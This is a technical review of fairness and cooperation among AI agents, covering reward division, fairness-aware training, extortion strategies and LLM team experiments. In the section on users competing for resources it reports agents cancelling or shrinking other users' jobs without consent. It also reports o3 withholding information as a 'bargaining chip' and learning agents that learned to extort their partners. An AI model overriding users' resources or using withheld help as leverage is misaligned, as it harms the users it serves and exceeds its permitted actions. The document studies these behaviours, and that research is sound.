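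The evidence on fair shares is weaker. The agreed shares differed from the expected ones by an average of 1.0 percentage point with the full method and 2.4 points when the agents reasoned about payments only before acting. But giving every hero 25% would have produced an average gap of 2.0 points, because the heroes contributed almost equally. A harder test would use heroes whose contributions are very different.

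More negotiation may narrow the gap. In one game at the hardest level, the gap averaged 2.5 points after each of the first two rounds and 0.5 after the third. Each extra round uses more tokens, which the agents' users have to pay for.

The third test uses ChatDEV, a simulated software company whose six roles negotiate how to divide the reward for a program. Hua and colleagues compared each role's share of the reward with a range based on its share of the code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a painting program, four of the six rewards were within range, and the other two were above it by less than 4 percentage points.

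The division for a body-mass calculator was less fair. The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and made half of the bug fixes, but got 25% of the reward, below its range of 31–47%. The technology chief made two of the six decisions and also got 25%, above its range of 5–12%. The programmer's share was at least 5.9 points too low for this task, although Hua and colleagues describe it as almost perfectly aligned.

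Persuasion can affect these shares, since the agents argue for their own importance. In the negotiation over the painting program, the chief executive asked for 20% and settled for 5%, while the programmer argued that no app would exist without a programmer and got 35%. An agent that does valuable work but negotiates poorly could get too little. The published results don't compare each role's payoff with a baseline, so they are evidence about proportionality and not about mutual benefit.

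### Fairness in the training reward

If agents are still learning, the developer can add a fairness term to their reward. This changes what the agents learn to do, but not what their users get for a given result.

#### Inequity aversion

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* took a model of human behaviour from economics and extended it to games that unfold over many steps. Each agent's training reward becomes

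*r*ᵢ − *a* × Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) ÷ (*n* − 1) − *g* × Σ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0) ÷ (*n* − 1),

where *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward, *e* is a running total of recent rewards that gradually fades, and the sums cover the other agents. The weight *a* penalises an agent for being behind the others, which the paper compares to envy. The weight *g* penalises it for being ahead, which the paper compares to guilt.

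Calculated from whole-episode payoffs for simplicity, A's training reward is 10 − 4.5*g* when C does all the cleaning and 7, with no penalty, when the agents take turns. A harvester therefore learns to prefer taking turns if *g* is above 2/3. The penalty also signals a problem to the agents before the damage from a polluted river does.

Envy, by contrast, gives C more reason to quit cleaning as *a* grows, because C's training reward for cleaning is 1 − 9*a*. Envy can still support cooperation if C can punish the harvesters, since punishment makes free-riding less attractive.

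Comparing raw rewards causes problems when agents have different opportunities. Demir and colleagues tested ten agents in Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, received heavy penalties and stopped moving. With a related method that rewards equality, the low earners seemed to target the high earners with a beam that removes an agent for 25 steps, because this narrowed the gap.

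Their remedy is to rescale each agent's recent reward between its own lowest and highest values so far, and compare the rescaled values. They also let the developer give more influential agents a heavier fairness penalty, and had agents estimate one another's results from local information. With all three changes, both groups harvested actively and used the beam less. The rescaling is a version of the zero-one rule, and it doesn't check whether any agent gains by cooperating.

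#### Proportional and alpha-fair learning

Another approach replaces the agents' total return with a score that gives more weight to agents with low returns. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses proportional fairness, which is the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected returns (the alpha-fair score at α = 1). During training, this divides the learning signal from each agent's reward by that agent's expected return.

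When seven agents played Cleanup, the group collected about 120 apples per episode under proportional fairness and about 40 when it trained on the total reward. Only two agents harvested under total-reward training, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. All seven collected similar numbers of apples under proportional fairness.

If agents trained on the total learned the best possible plan, no other objective could produce a higher total. The agents trained on the total collected 40 apples because they failed to learn a good plan, and the fairer objective apparently made one easier to find. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, so agents that started near the orchard had an early advantage. Longer training might change the result.

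Xu and colleagues also varied the weight each agent gives to the others' returns relative to its own. The group collected the most apples when this weight was 0.7 and the fewest when it was 1, where all the agents pursue the same objective. Gini coefficients stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2.

They also calculate the weight at which mutual cooperation becomes stable in the prisoner's dilemma. It must be at least log(*T*/*R*) ÷ log(*R*/*S*), where *T* is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *S* the payoff for being exploited. The usual payoffs include a zero, which has no logarithm, so the developer has to add a constant to every payoff. Adding 1 gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. The constant therefore changes how much concern for others this method requires, even though it doesn't change an ordinary player's choices.

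*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* tested α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in Cleanup and Harvest. Higher values generally gave lower Gini coefficients. Total reward in Harvest was slightly higher than when agents were trained to maximize that total, but in Cleanup the advantage was minimal. Above α = 1, training often became unstable because it depended too heavily on the agents that were learning worst.

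None of these scores compares an agent's reward with what it could earn alone, so an agent may still lose by cooperating. A developer can avoid this by first setting a minimum reward for each agent, then using the fairness score to choose among the results that meet those minimums.

#### Combining altruism and fairness

The Altruistic and Fairness Preference of Wei and colleagues combines concern for the other agent's return with a preference for equal returns. For two agents with positive returns, the training target is

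(*s* × own return^ρ + (1 − *s*) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *s* is the weight on the agent's own return and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. With *s* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, returns of 100 and 20 score about 52, while 60 and 60 score 60. At ρ = 1 both pairs would score 60.

Wei and colleagues compared this method with others in two-agent Cleanup, in a hard version where half of all cleaning attempts fail:

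| Training reward | Collective score | Equality | Trials in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

These averages correspond to roughly 190 and 120 apples per episode for the two agents with the combined method, compared with 100 and 20 when each learned from its own score. Both agents therefore gained relative to self-interested learners. Inequity aversion made the division more even but did not reliably raise the total.

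Giving more weight to the other agent's return in the formula increased the amount of cleaning, but equality fell sharply when an agent gave almost no weight to its own return. A stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning and the apples more evenly, but had no clear effect on how much the agents cleaned. In the normal version of the game, both agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 trials. In Harvest, the combined method raised the collective score from 0.49 to 0.72 compared with self-interested learning, while equality fell from 0.99 to 0.96.

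#### Penalising gaps between groups

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, modify PPO, a standard training algorithm, to penalise reward differences between classes of agents or users. Their method, Fair-PPO, subtracts one penalty for the gap between two groups' past rewards and another for the gap between their predicted future rewards.

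One test simulates a hospital where three learning agents route patients, assign escorts and move doctors between wards. The fairness penalty compares patients who have a mobility impairment with those who don't. The fairest version reduced the gap in rewards by 22%, from 6.83 to 5.31, but the number of patients treated per day fell by 35%, from 106 to 69. With a milder penalty, the gap fell only to 6.62, and the hospital treated as many patients as before.

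With SOTO, a method that trains on an alpha-fair score, the hospital treated 240 patients a day with a gap of 9.10. Impaired patients might prefer that hospital despite the larger gap, because it treats many more people. The gap doesn't measure how well either group does, so a developer who penalizes the gap should also set a minimum outcome for each group.

### Rotating the costly role

If A, B and C take turns cleaning, each averages 7 points, the same as with the side payments but without any transfer. Rotation is useful when agents can't transfer their payoffs, such as completed work for different users. In the episode when it cleans, each agent still gets 2 points less than its baseline.

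Rotation reduces the total reward more when one agent is much better at the role. Suppose the harvesters get 10 points each when C cleans but only 6 when A or B cleans, and the cleaner always gets 1. A full rotation then gives A and B an average of 5.7 points each and C 4.3. Everyone is still above 3, but the total is 15.7 instead of the 21 they would get if C always cleaned. It would be better to let C clean every time and compensate it with points.

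An agent that has already had its turns in the better role may also refuse to clean when its turn comes. Short turns within an episode reduce this risk, because less is at stake each time. If one developer controls the system, the software can assign the roles. Agents that belong to different users may need a contract that penalises skipping a turn.

### What no division rule can guarantee

Three results in economics limit these remedies. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if a team's members can see only their joint output and always divide all of it among themselves, no rule for dividing it will generally lead each member to put in the best amount of effort.

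For example, three agents can each do a piece of work that loses them 4 points and adds 10 to the total. If all three work, there are 30 points to share, and if one doesn't, there are 20. The total doesn't show which agent stopped, so the sharing rule has to deter all three at once. Each agent's share must fall by at least 4 points when the total drops to 20, or 12 points altogether. But the total falls by only 10, so no way of sharing it can deter all three.

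The rule can work if the group doesn't keep everything. For instance, each agent could get 10 points if the total is 30 and nothing otherwise, with any smaller total going to an outsider. Each agent then gains 6 by working if the others work. But a single accident would leave every agent with nothing, and an agent has no reason to work if the others don't. A better solution for language-model agents is often to record who did what, since Holmström's result applies only when individual effort is hidden, though the logs may still not show whether the work was any good.

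The second result concerns bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the possible valuations overlap, no procedure can meet these three conditions without outside money: neither side expects to lose by taking part, both do best by acting on their true valuations, and they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

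Each side gains by misstating its valuation. One way to remove this incentive is to charge the buyer the seller's valuation and pay the seller the buyer's. If the seller's valuation is $8 and the buyer's is $12, somebody else has to supply the missing $4. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals have to fail. When both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure allows a trade only if the buyer's valuation is at least $25 higher than the seller's. It misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so it still achieves 84% of the possible gains.

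An agent that reports its own baseline can also ask for a higher floor or side payment by exaggerating that baseline. If every agent does this, the floors may add up to more than the group can earn. Measuring baselines in solo runs avoids this problem, provided the agents can't gain by performing differently in those runs.

Finally, a division can benefit every agent and still give some subgroup a reason to leave. In economics, the *core* is the set of divisions under which no individual or subgroup could do better by leaving. In the running example, the Shapley division is in the core. Division Y is only just in it, because B and C together get 12 points, exactly what they could earn as a pair.

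The core can also be empty. Suppose the group still earns 30 points, but any two agents could earn 21 without the third. Each agent is in two of the three pairs, so keeping every pair from leaving would take (21 + 21 + 21) ÷ 2 = 31.5 points, more than the group earns. If each agent gets 10 points, all three do better than they would alone, but any two could leave and get 10.5 each. Adding 1.5 points from outside the group would keep it together, as would a binding agreement not to leave.

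## Whether fairer groups cooperate more

Developers who even out payoffs often hope that the agents will also cooperate better. In several experiments, groups with even payoffs do have high totals, but there are three possible explanations:

- *Cooperation produces fairness.* Agents that help one another all get something done, so their results become more alike.
- *Fairness sustains cooperation.* Agents that get a reasonable share keep helping, and agents that get a poor share stop.
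- *The scores move together for arithmetical reasons.* The total and the Gini coefficient come from the same list of payoffs, so a change in one can shift the other.

Making payoffs more equal improves cooperation only if fairness sustains cooperation. A correlation between the two scores can't show that it does, because all three explanations predict a correlation.

### Equality with and without cooperation

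In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, five commercial models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, for 10,000 pairs in all. The researchers multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and varied the prompt's language and persona. An appendix on fairness adds a sixth model, which brings the number of pairs to 12,000, and puts the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1:

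| What happens in every round | Payoffs | Total | Equality (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| One exploits the other | 1 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both cooperate | 0.8 and 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |

The recorded games follow the V shape described earlier, with payoffs least equal where one player exploited the other. Both players finished with the same payoff in 31.9% of pairs, which they could have done by cooperating, defecting or taking turns exploiting each other.

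The players' payoffs in a round differ only if one cooperates and the other defects. Over a whole game, the gap between their average payoffs on this scale therefore equals the gap between their rates of cooperation. If one player cooperates in 7 rounds out of 10 and its partner in 4, the partner averages 0.3 more per round, regardless of which rounds those are. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner finishes 15 points ahead. The payoff gap in this game only measures who cooperated more and by how much, so we can't tell from it whether either player cares about fairness.

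The payoff gap correlated at 0.90 with the share of rounds in which one player exploited the other. The correlation is below 1 because exploitation in one direction cancels exploitation in the other. Payoffs can become more or less equal as cooperation rises, depending on which pairs the tester looks at. A little more cooperation usually means more exploitation and less equality among pairs that mostly defect, but less exploitation and more equality among pairs that mostly cooperate.

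Changing the payoff scale changed how much the models cooperated but had no detectable effect on equality. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of rounds at the smallest scale and in 91% when the payoffs were twice the standard size. Across all six models, the share of players who never cooperated fell from 21.3% at the smallest scale to 8.9% at the largest. The average payoff gap changed by only 0.0004 for each tenfold increase in scale (p = 0.85). This doesn't prove that cooperation and equality are unrelated, because a V-shaped relationship between them can produce a flat average, and the models' cooperation moved in different directions. But a developer who monitored only the gap would have missed a large change in behaviour.

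A player's payoff depended almost entirely on how much its partner cooperated. Payoff had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the partner's cooperation and −0.02 with the player's own, so a low payoff in this game is a sign of an uncooperative partner.

These results depend on both players facing the same payoffs. When seats differ, as in the running example, payoffs can be very unequal even if everyone cooperates fully.

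### When helping is free

Yadav and colleagues gave groups of ten agents tasks that involve no conflict of interest. The agents need one another's information, lose nothing by sharing it, and are all told in the prompt to maximise the group's revenue.

Groups in which completed tasks were spread more evenly also completed more tasks, but their agents were not clearly more likely to help when asked. Across the eight models, the Gini coefficient of completed tasks has a rank correlation of −0.95 with the number of tasks the group completed. Its rank correlation with the rate of helping is only −0.55, and with so few models, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in six. Adjusting for output weakens this second correlation to −0.10. GPT-5-mini answered fewer requests than GPT-4.1-mini (45% against 77%) but had a more even spread of completed tasks (a Gini of 0.133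 against 0.443).

Chance can explain part of the link between fairness and output, because random scattering alone would give groups that complete more tasks a lower expected Gini and make them look fairer. For the 12 or so tasks that GPT-4.1-mini's groups completed, the Gini expected from random scattering is near 0.44.

A ceiling on completed tasks has a similar effect on the best groups. Each agent has two tasks at a time and normally needs two rounds to finish them, so it can complete only about 20 in a 20-round episode. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten agents completed 161 in total. With a limit of 20 each, even the most unequal division of those 161 tasks would have a Gini of only about 0.19.

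#### Forcing agents to help

In one condition, software truthfully answered every request on the agents' behalf. The agents still decided what to ask for and when to submit their tasks.

| Model | Tasks when agents answer | Tasks when software answers | Gini when agents answer | Gini when software answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 193.6 | 0.206 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 194.4 | 0.133 | 0.019 |
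| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 29.4 | 0.443 | 0.317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 52.2 | 0.217 | 0.306 |

This experiment is the best evidence here that cooperation can produce fairness, because it varied the amount of help directly. With o3, guaranteed help raised output more than fivefold and nearly eliminated the inequality. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, output fell slightly and inequality rose. Help seems to even out the results only when the agents can turn it into finished tasks.

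#### Paying agents to help

Yadav and colleagues also tried paying the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it shared, when a completed task was worth $10,000:

| Model | Tasks, before and after | Gini, before and after | Requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 → 100.0 | 0.206 → 0.080 | 60% → 69% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 → 137.3 | 0.133 → 0.070 | 45% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 → 137.3 | 0.110 → 0.078 | 52% → 62% |
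| o3-mini | 102.8 → 123.0 | 0.075 → 0.079 | 95% → 104% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 → 14.2 | 0.443 → 0.260 | 77% → 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 → 68.2 | 0.217 → 0.179 | 66% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 → 162.8 | 0.035 → 0.056 | 108% → 126% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 → 125.8 | 0.078 → 0.093 | 88% → 75% |

(Rates above 100% mean that agents also sent information nobody had asked for.)

The bonus helped most where agents had been withholding information, and it nearly tripled o3's output. With the bonus, o3's groups completed 100 tasks and had a Gini of 0.080, almost the same as o3-mini's groups without it, which completed 103 and had a Gini of 0.075. We would expect this if evenness depends mostly on output. GPT-4.1-mini is an exception, since its Gini fell a lot while its output barely rose.

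Senders can receive up to $4,000 for the four pieces that a $10,000 task needs, and this money comes from outside the group. The published Gini counts only completed tasks, so it doesn't show how evenly the agents' total earnings were spread.

The bonus increased cooperation by rewarding it rather than by correcting an unfair division. Telling agents to request what they need, send what others ask for and submit at once also raised GPT-5-mini's output, to 156.8 tasks, more than the bonus did, and lowered its Gini coefficient to 0.042. For o3, instructions raised output only to 62.8 tasks.

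The private notes don't suggest that the agents withheld information because they felt unfairly treated. In 39% of o3's notes, the researchers' text search found language about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The search found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. These notes may be rationalisations rather than the real reasons for a choice, but models in CoopEval also rarely mentioned inequity as a reason.

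### When users compete for the same resources

If a group can't serve everyone, cooperation may require an uneven division. Paliskara and colleagues studied this with one agent per user and a shared overnight computing budget. In the ten scenarios with four users, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents spread results more evenly among users, as measured by the Jain index, than teams of Claude Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. Opus 5 agents also never stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode.

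Comparing the two Claude models suggests that fairness and performance go together, since Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best achievable result over all scenarios and Sonnet 5 teams reached 12%. But Opus 5 may simply be more capable. A team that finishes little work is also likely to finish it for only one or two users, which pushes the Jain index towards its minimum of 0.25. The researchers excluded episodes in which all four users got nothing, because the index is undefined for them.

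Comparing episodes of the same scenario suggests the opposite, because groups usually scored higher when agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent. These takeovers can move tokens from a low-value job to a high-value one, or prevent several jobs from all running out of budget halfway. The researchers didn't assign takeovers at random, so we can't tell whether the takeovers caused the higher scores. Still, a developer who used the group score to choose between agents might select the ones that override other users.

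Adding a team leader improved the score in teams of every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best achievable result. The leader was told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares. No version had a leader who was told to divide the budget equally, so the improvement may come from having a leader rather than from those instructions.

#### Requests that make the division less equal

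The same researchers tested agents that arrange group meals and trips, where one user in each group makes a special request. A single coordinator honoured the request in 88% of episodes with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5. Teams with one agent per user honoured it in 44% of episodes with Opus 5 and 37% with Sonnet 5.

A more equal division wouldn't necessarily have helped these users. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks for two plain side dishes so that the others can eat properly. An order that follows his request spends $15.40 on him and between $24.50 and $26.50 on each of the others, for a Gini of 0.093. Spending $23 on each person would lower the Gini to 0 but ignore his request.

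The failures had more to do with timing. In 94–99% of episodes that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47–67% of them. Agents honoured the request in 56–68% of episodes when the message was in context, compared with 19–36% when it wasn't.

To test a remedy, the researchers reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule. For Sonnet 5, the rule raised the rate from 30% to 62%. The rule improved cooperation without changing anyone's payoff for a given order.

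### Extortion

Cooperation can also continue when one player deliberately keeps most of the gains. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), by William Press and Freeman Dyson, describes *extortion strategies* that fix the extorter's surplus at a chosen multiple of its partner's, whatever the partner does.

Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the 1 point from mutual defection as the baseline. An extorter that wants three times its partner's surplus can follow this rule:

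| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × partner's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the extorter's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counted as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. Over a long game, these differences average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number to its left, so the last column also averages zero. The extorter's average surplus must therefore be three times its partner's.

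A partner that always cooperates gets 1.91 points a round, and the extorter, which defects in 36% of rounds, gets 3.73. If the partner always defects instead, both get 1 point a round. Full cooperation therefore gains the partner 0.91 points a round and the extorter 2.73. Although this division is uneven, a partner whose only goal is to maximize its own points should cooperate fully.

Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, refusal would also give a perfect equality score, because each player would get 1 point.

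Extortion is risky if partners refuse unfair terms. Steady mutual cooperation would give the extorter a surplus of 2, while extortion gives it 2.73 if the partner accepts and 0 if the partner refuses. Extortion therefore gives it more on average than cooperation only if the partner accepts more than 73% of the time.

#### How people respond

People sometimes give up money to resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortionate opponents outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous opponents. People refused to cooperate fully with extorters, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the extorters' earnings more.

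Other experiments found that extortion can succeed. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played long games and knew their opponent was a computer. After some learning, they cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous opponents, and more than half of the extorters had a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may mind unfairness less when no other person benefits from it. If language-model agents behave similarly, their resistance to extortion could depend on whether they think their opponent is a person or a program.

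In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player in each group could replace a partner. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extorters. They earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while in groups without an extorter, the player with power and the partners each earned 22.1. Despite earning less, the extorters' partners cooperated in 59% of rounds, compared with 52% in groups without an extorter, although that difference could be chance. The threat of replacement may have kept them cooperating on worse terms.

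Extorters may also persist when their partners resist. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), partners kept defecting even though they would have earned more by cooperating fully, and this didn't make the extorters fairer. Judging by the title, the likely reason is that players earned extra for being more competitive. A developer who ranks agents by whether they beat their partners, instead of by their own payoffs, could create the same incentive.

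#### Extortion among learning agents

Agents can learn extortion without anyone programming it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that took into account how their partners would learn were trained against partners that simply adapted to their own rewards, and learned to extort them. The extortion strategies were close to those of Press and Dyson.

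But when these agents met one another, they moved towards mutual cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a similar process in agents that adapt to a partner within an episode. Adapting makes them vulnerable to extortion, and two agents that have learned to extort push each other towards cooperation. Cooperation therefore doesn't require agents to be fair first, since two agents that each try to get an unfair share can end up with equal shares. An agent that can't apply the same pressure may remain exploited.

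#### What language models might do

Few studies test language models against extorters. For example, none of the 13 fixed opponents in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) is an extorter. Experiments with other opponents give some idea of how a model might respond to extorters.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 well-known strategies. The models tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and forgive some of it. Retaliation would make them harder to extort. Against the extorter in the table, a partner that copies the extorter's last move ends up in permanent mutual defection, after about nine rounds on average if both start by cooperating. Forgiveness would make full cooperation, and thus exploitation, more likely.

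In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), a language model played against an opponent that defected at random. The model defected more as its opponent did, up to an opponent defection rate of about 40%, where its response levelled off. If the opponent began by defecting, the model didn't readily cooperate afterwards. The extorter above defects in 36% of rounds against a full cooperator, which is close to that level, so this model might well defect against it too. But unlike the random opponent, an extorter rewards cooperation, and a model that adapts to this might cooperate.

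Neither experiment can show whether models object to unfairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player that cooperates more always earns less, so an agent that punishes defection behaves much like an agent that dislikes having the smaller payoff.

### Whether losing agents withdraw

If fairness sustains cooperation, agents that get a poor deal should contribute less. Huynh and colleagues tested this fairly directly by placing one language model with five scripted partners that never contributed to a shared pool. Each player had 40 units and the target was 120, so the model could not reach it alone and anything it contributed was lost. For instance, if it contributed 20 units and the risk of catastrophe was 50%, it could expect to end with 10 units while each partner expected 20. The best response was to contribute nothing, but none of the five models adopted it.

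The prompt in this test didn't tell the models to maximise their own payoffs, and it described the pool as a climate account that the group had to fill. In separate games without a risk of catastrophe, where contributing was also pointless, most models contributed less when the prompt told them that only their own payoff mattered. The reluctance to withdraw may therefore come partly from the instructions.

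People can also respond to unfair partners by punishing them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and language models in a four-player public goods game. When players could punish one another, people's contributions in the last round rose by about 12 tokens, while the models' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32. Being punished was almost uncorrelated with punishing others in the next round (−0.13 to +0.12). Some models punished the biggest contributor from the first round, before anyone had treated them badly. Developers who let agents punish free riders therefore can't assume that the agents will use punishment to enforce fairness.

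An agent may be inactive for reasons other than a poor share of the reward. In Paliskara and colleagues' shared-budget test, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the proportion fell from 82% to 25%. An agent that never acts can't have cut back because its earlier help went unrewarded, but it may be waiting for another agent to take charge.

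To prevent agents from comparing themselves with others, Yadav and colleagues hid the other agents' earnings, along with public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 22% for o3, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Comparison might discourage some models, but the cause is unclear because all three kinds of information were hidden at once.

Owners may withdraw their agents even if the agents keep cooperating. Huynh and colleagues simulated this pressure by letting models that earned more replace models that earned less. Two players in the same group face the same outcome, so whoever contributes less always has higher expected earnings, unless a catastrophe is certain to wipe out both. With only one group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and the group reached its target less often. In a larger population with randomly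 mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share. An owner who compares an agent only with its teammates may therefore replace a good cooperator that would look successful next to agents in other groups.

Some owners may prefer an agent that treats others unfairly. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, people elected representatives to play a similar game for them and favoured those who got other groups to make up for what their own group didn't contribute. If owners choose agents the same way, selection could reward agents that maintain cooperation on unequal terms.

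### An experiment that could establish the cause

To find out whether fairness sustains cooperation, a tester can vary the division while holding the total fixed. In the running example, the three agents earn 30 points in each round that they work together, and a program divides the points. After every round, each agent chooses whether to stay. If C leaves, it earns its solo 3 points and A and B earn 18 as a pair. The tester assigns each series of rounds to one of three divisions at random:

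| Division | A | B | C | Smallest surplus | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16 | 12 | 2 | −1 | 0.311 |
| Y | 18 | 8 | 4 | +1 | 0.311 |
| Equal surplus | 11 | 11 | 8 | +5 | 0.067 |

X and Y have the same total reward and the same Gini coefficient, so if C leaves more often under X, a difference in overall evenness can't be the reason. C probably leaves because it earns less under X than it would alone.

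Comparing Y with the equal-surplus division is less conclusive, because C's own payoff doubles from 4 to 8. C might stay because of the extra points, regardless of what the others get. The tester can check this by hiding A's and B's payoffs from C in half of the series under Y. C gets 4 points either way, so if it leaves more often when it can see the others' payoffs, including A's 18, those payoffs must affect its decision.

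The prompts should state each agent's goal and its solo payoff, and avoid words such as "fair" and "partner". The tester should rotate the models through the seats and clear their memory between series. If C stays to the end in 90% of series under one condition, detecting a drop to 80% under another takes about 200 series per condition. (This assumes a two-sided 5% test with 80% power.)

An agent may also stay but do less work. To measure that, the tester can let each agent choose how many items to check in a round, while the program pays fixed amounts regardless. If pay depended on the number of items, C would earn less for each extra item under a less generous division, and it might work less for that reason alone. With fixed pay, no agent earns more by working harder, so if C does less when it can see the others' payoffs, a weaker incentive can't be the reason.
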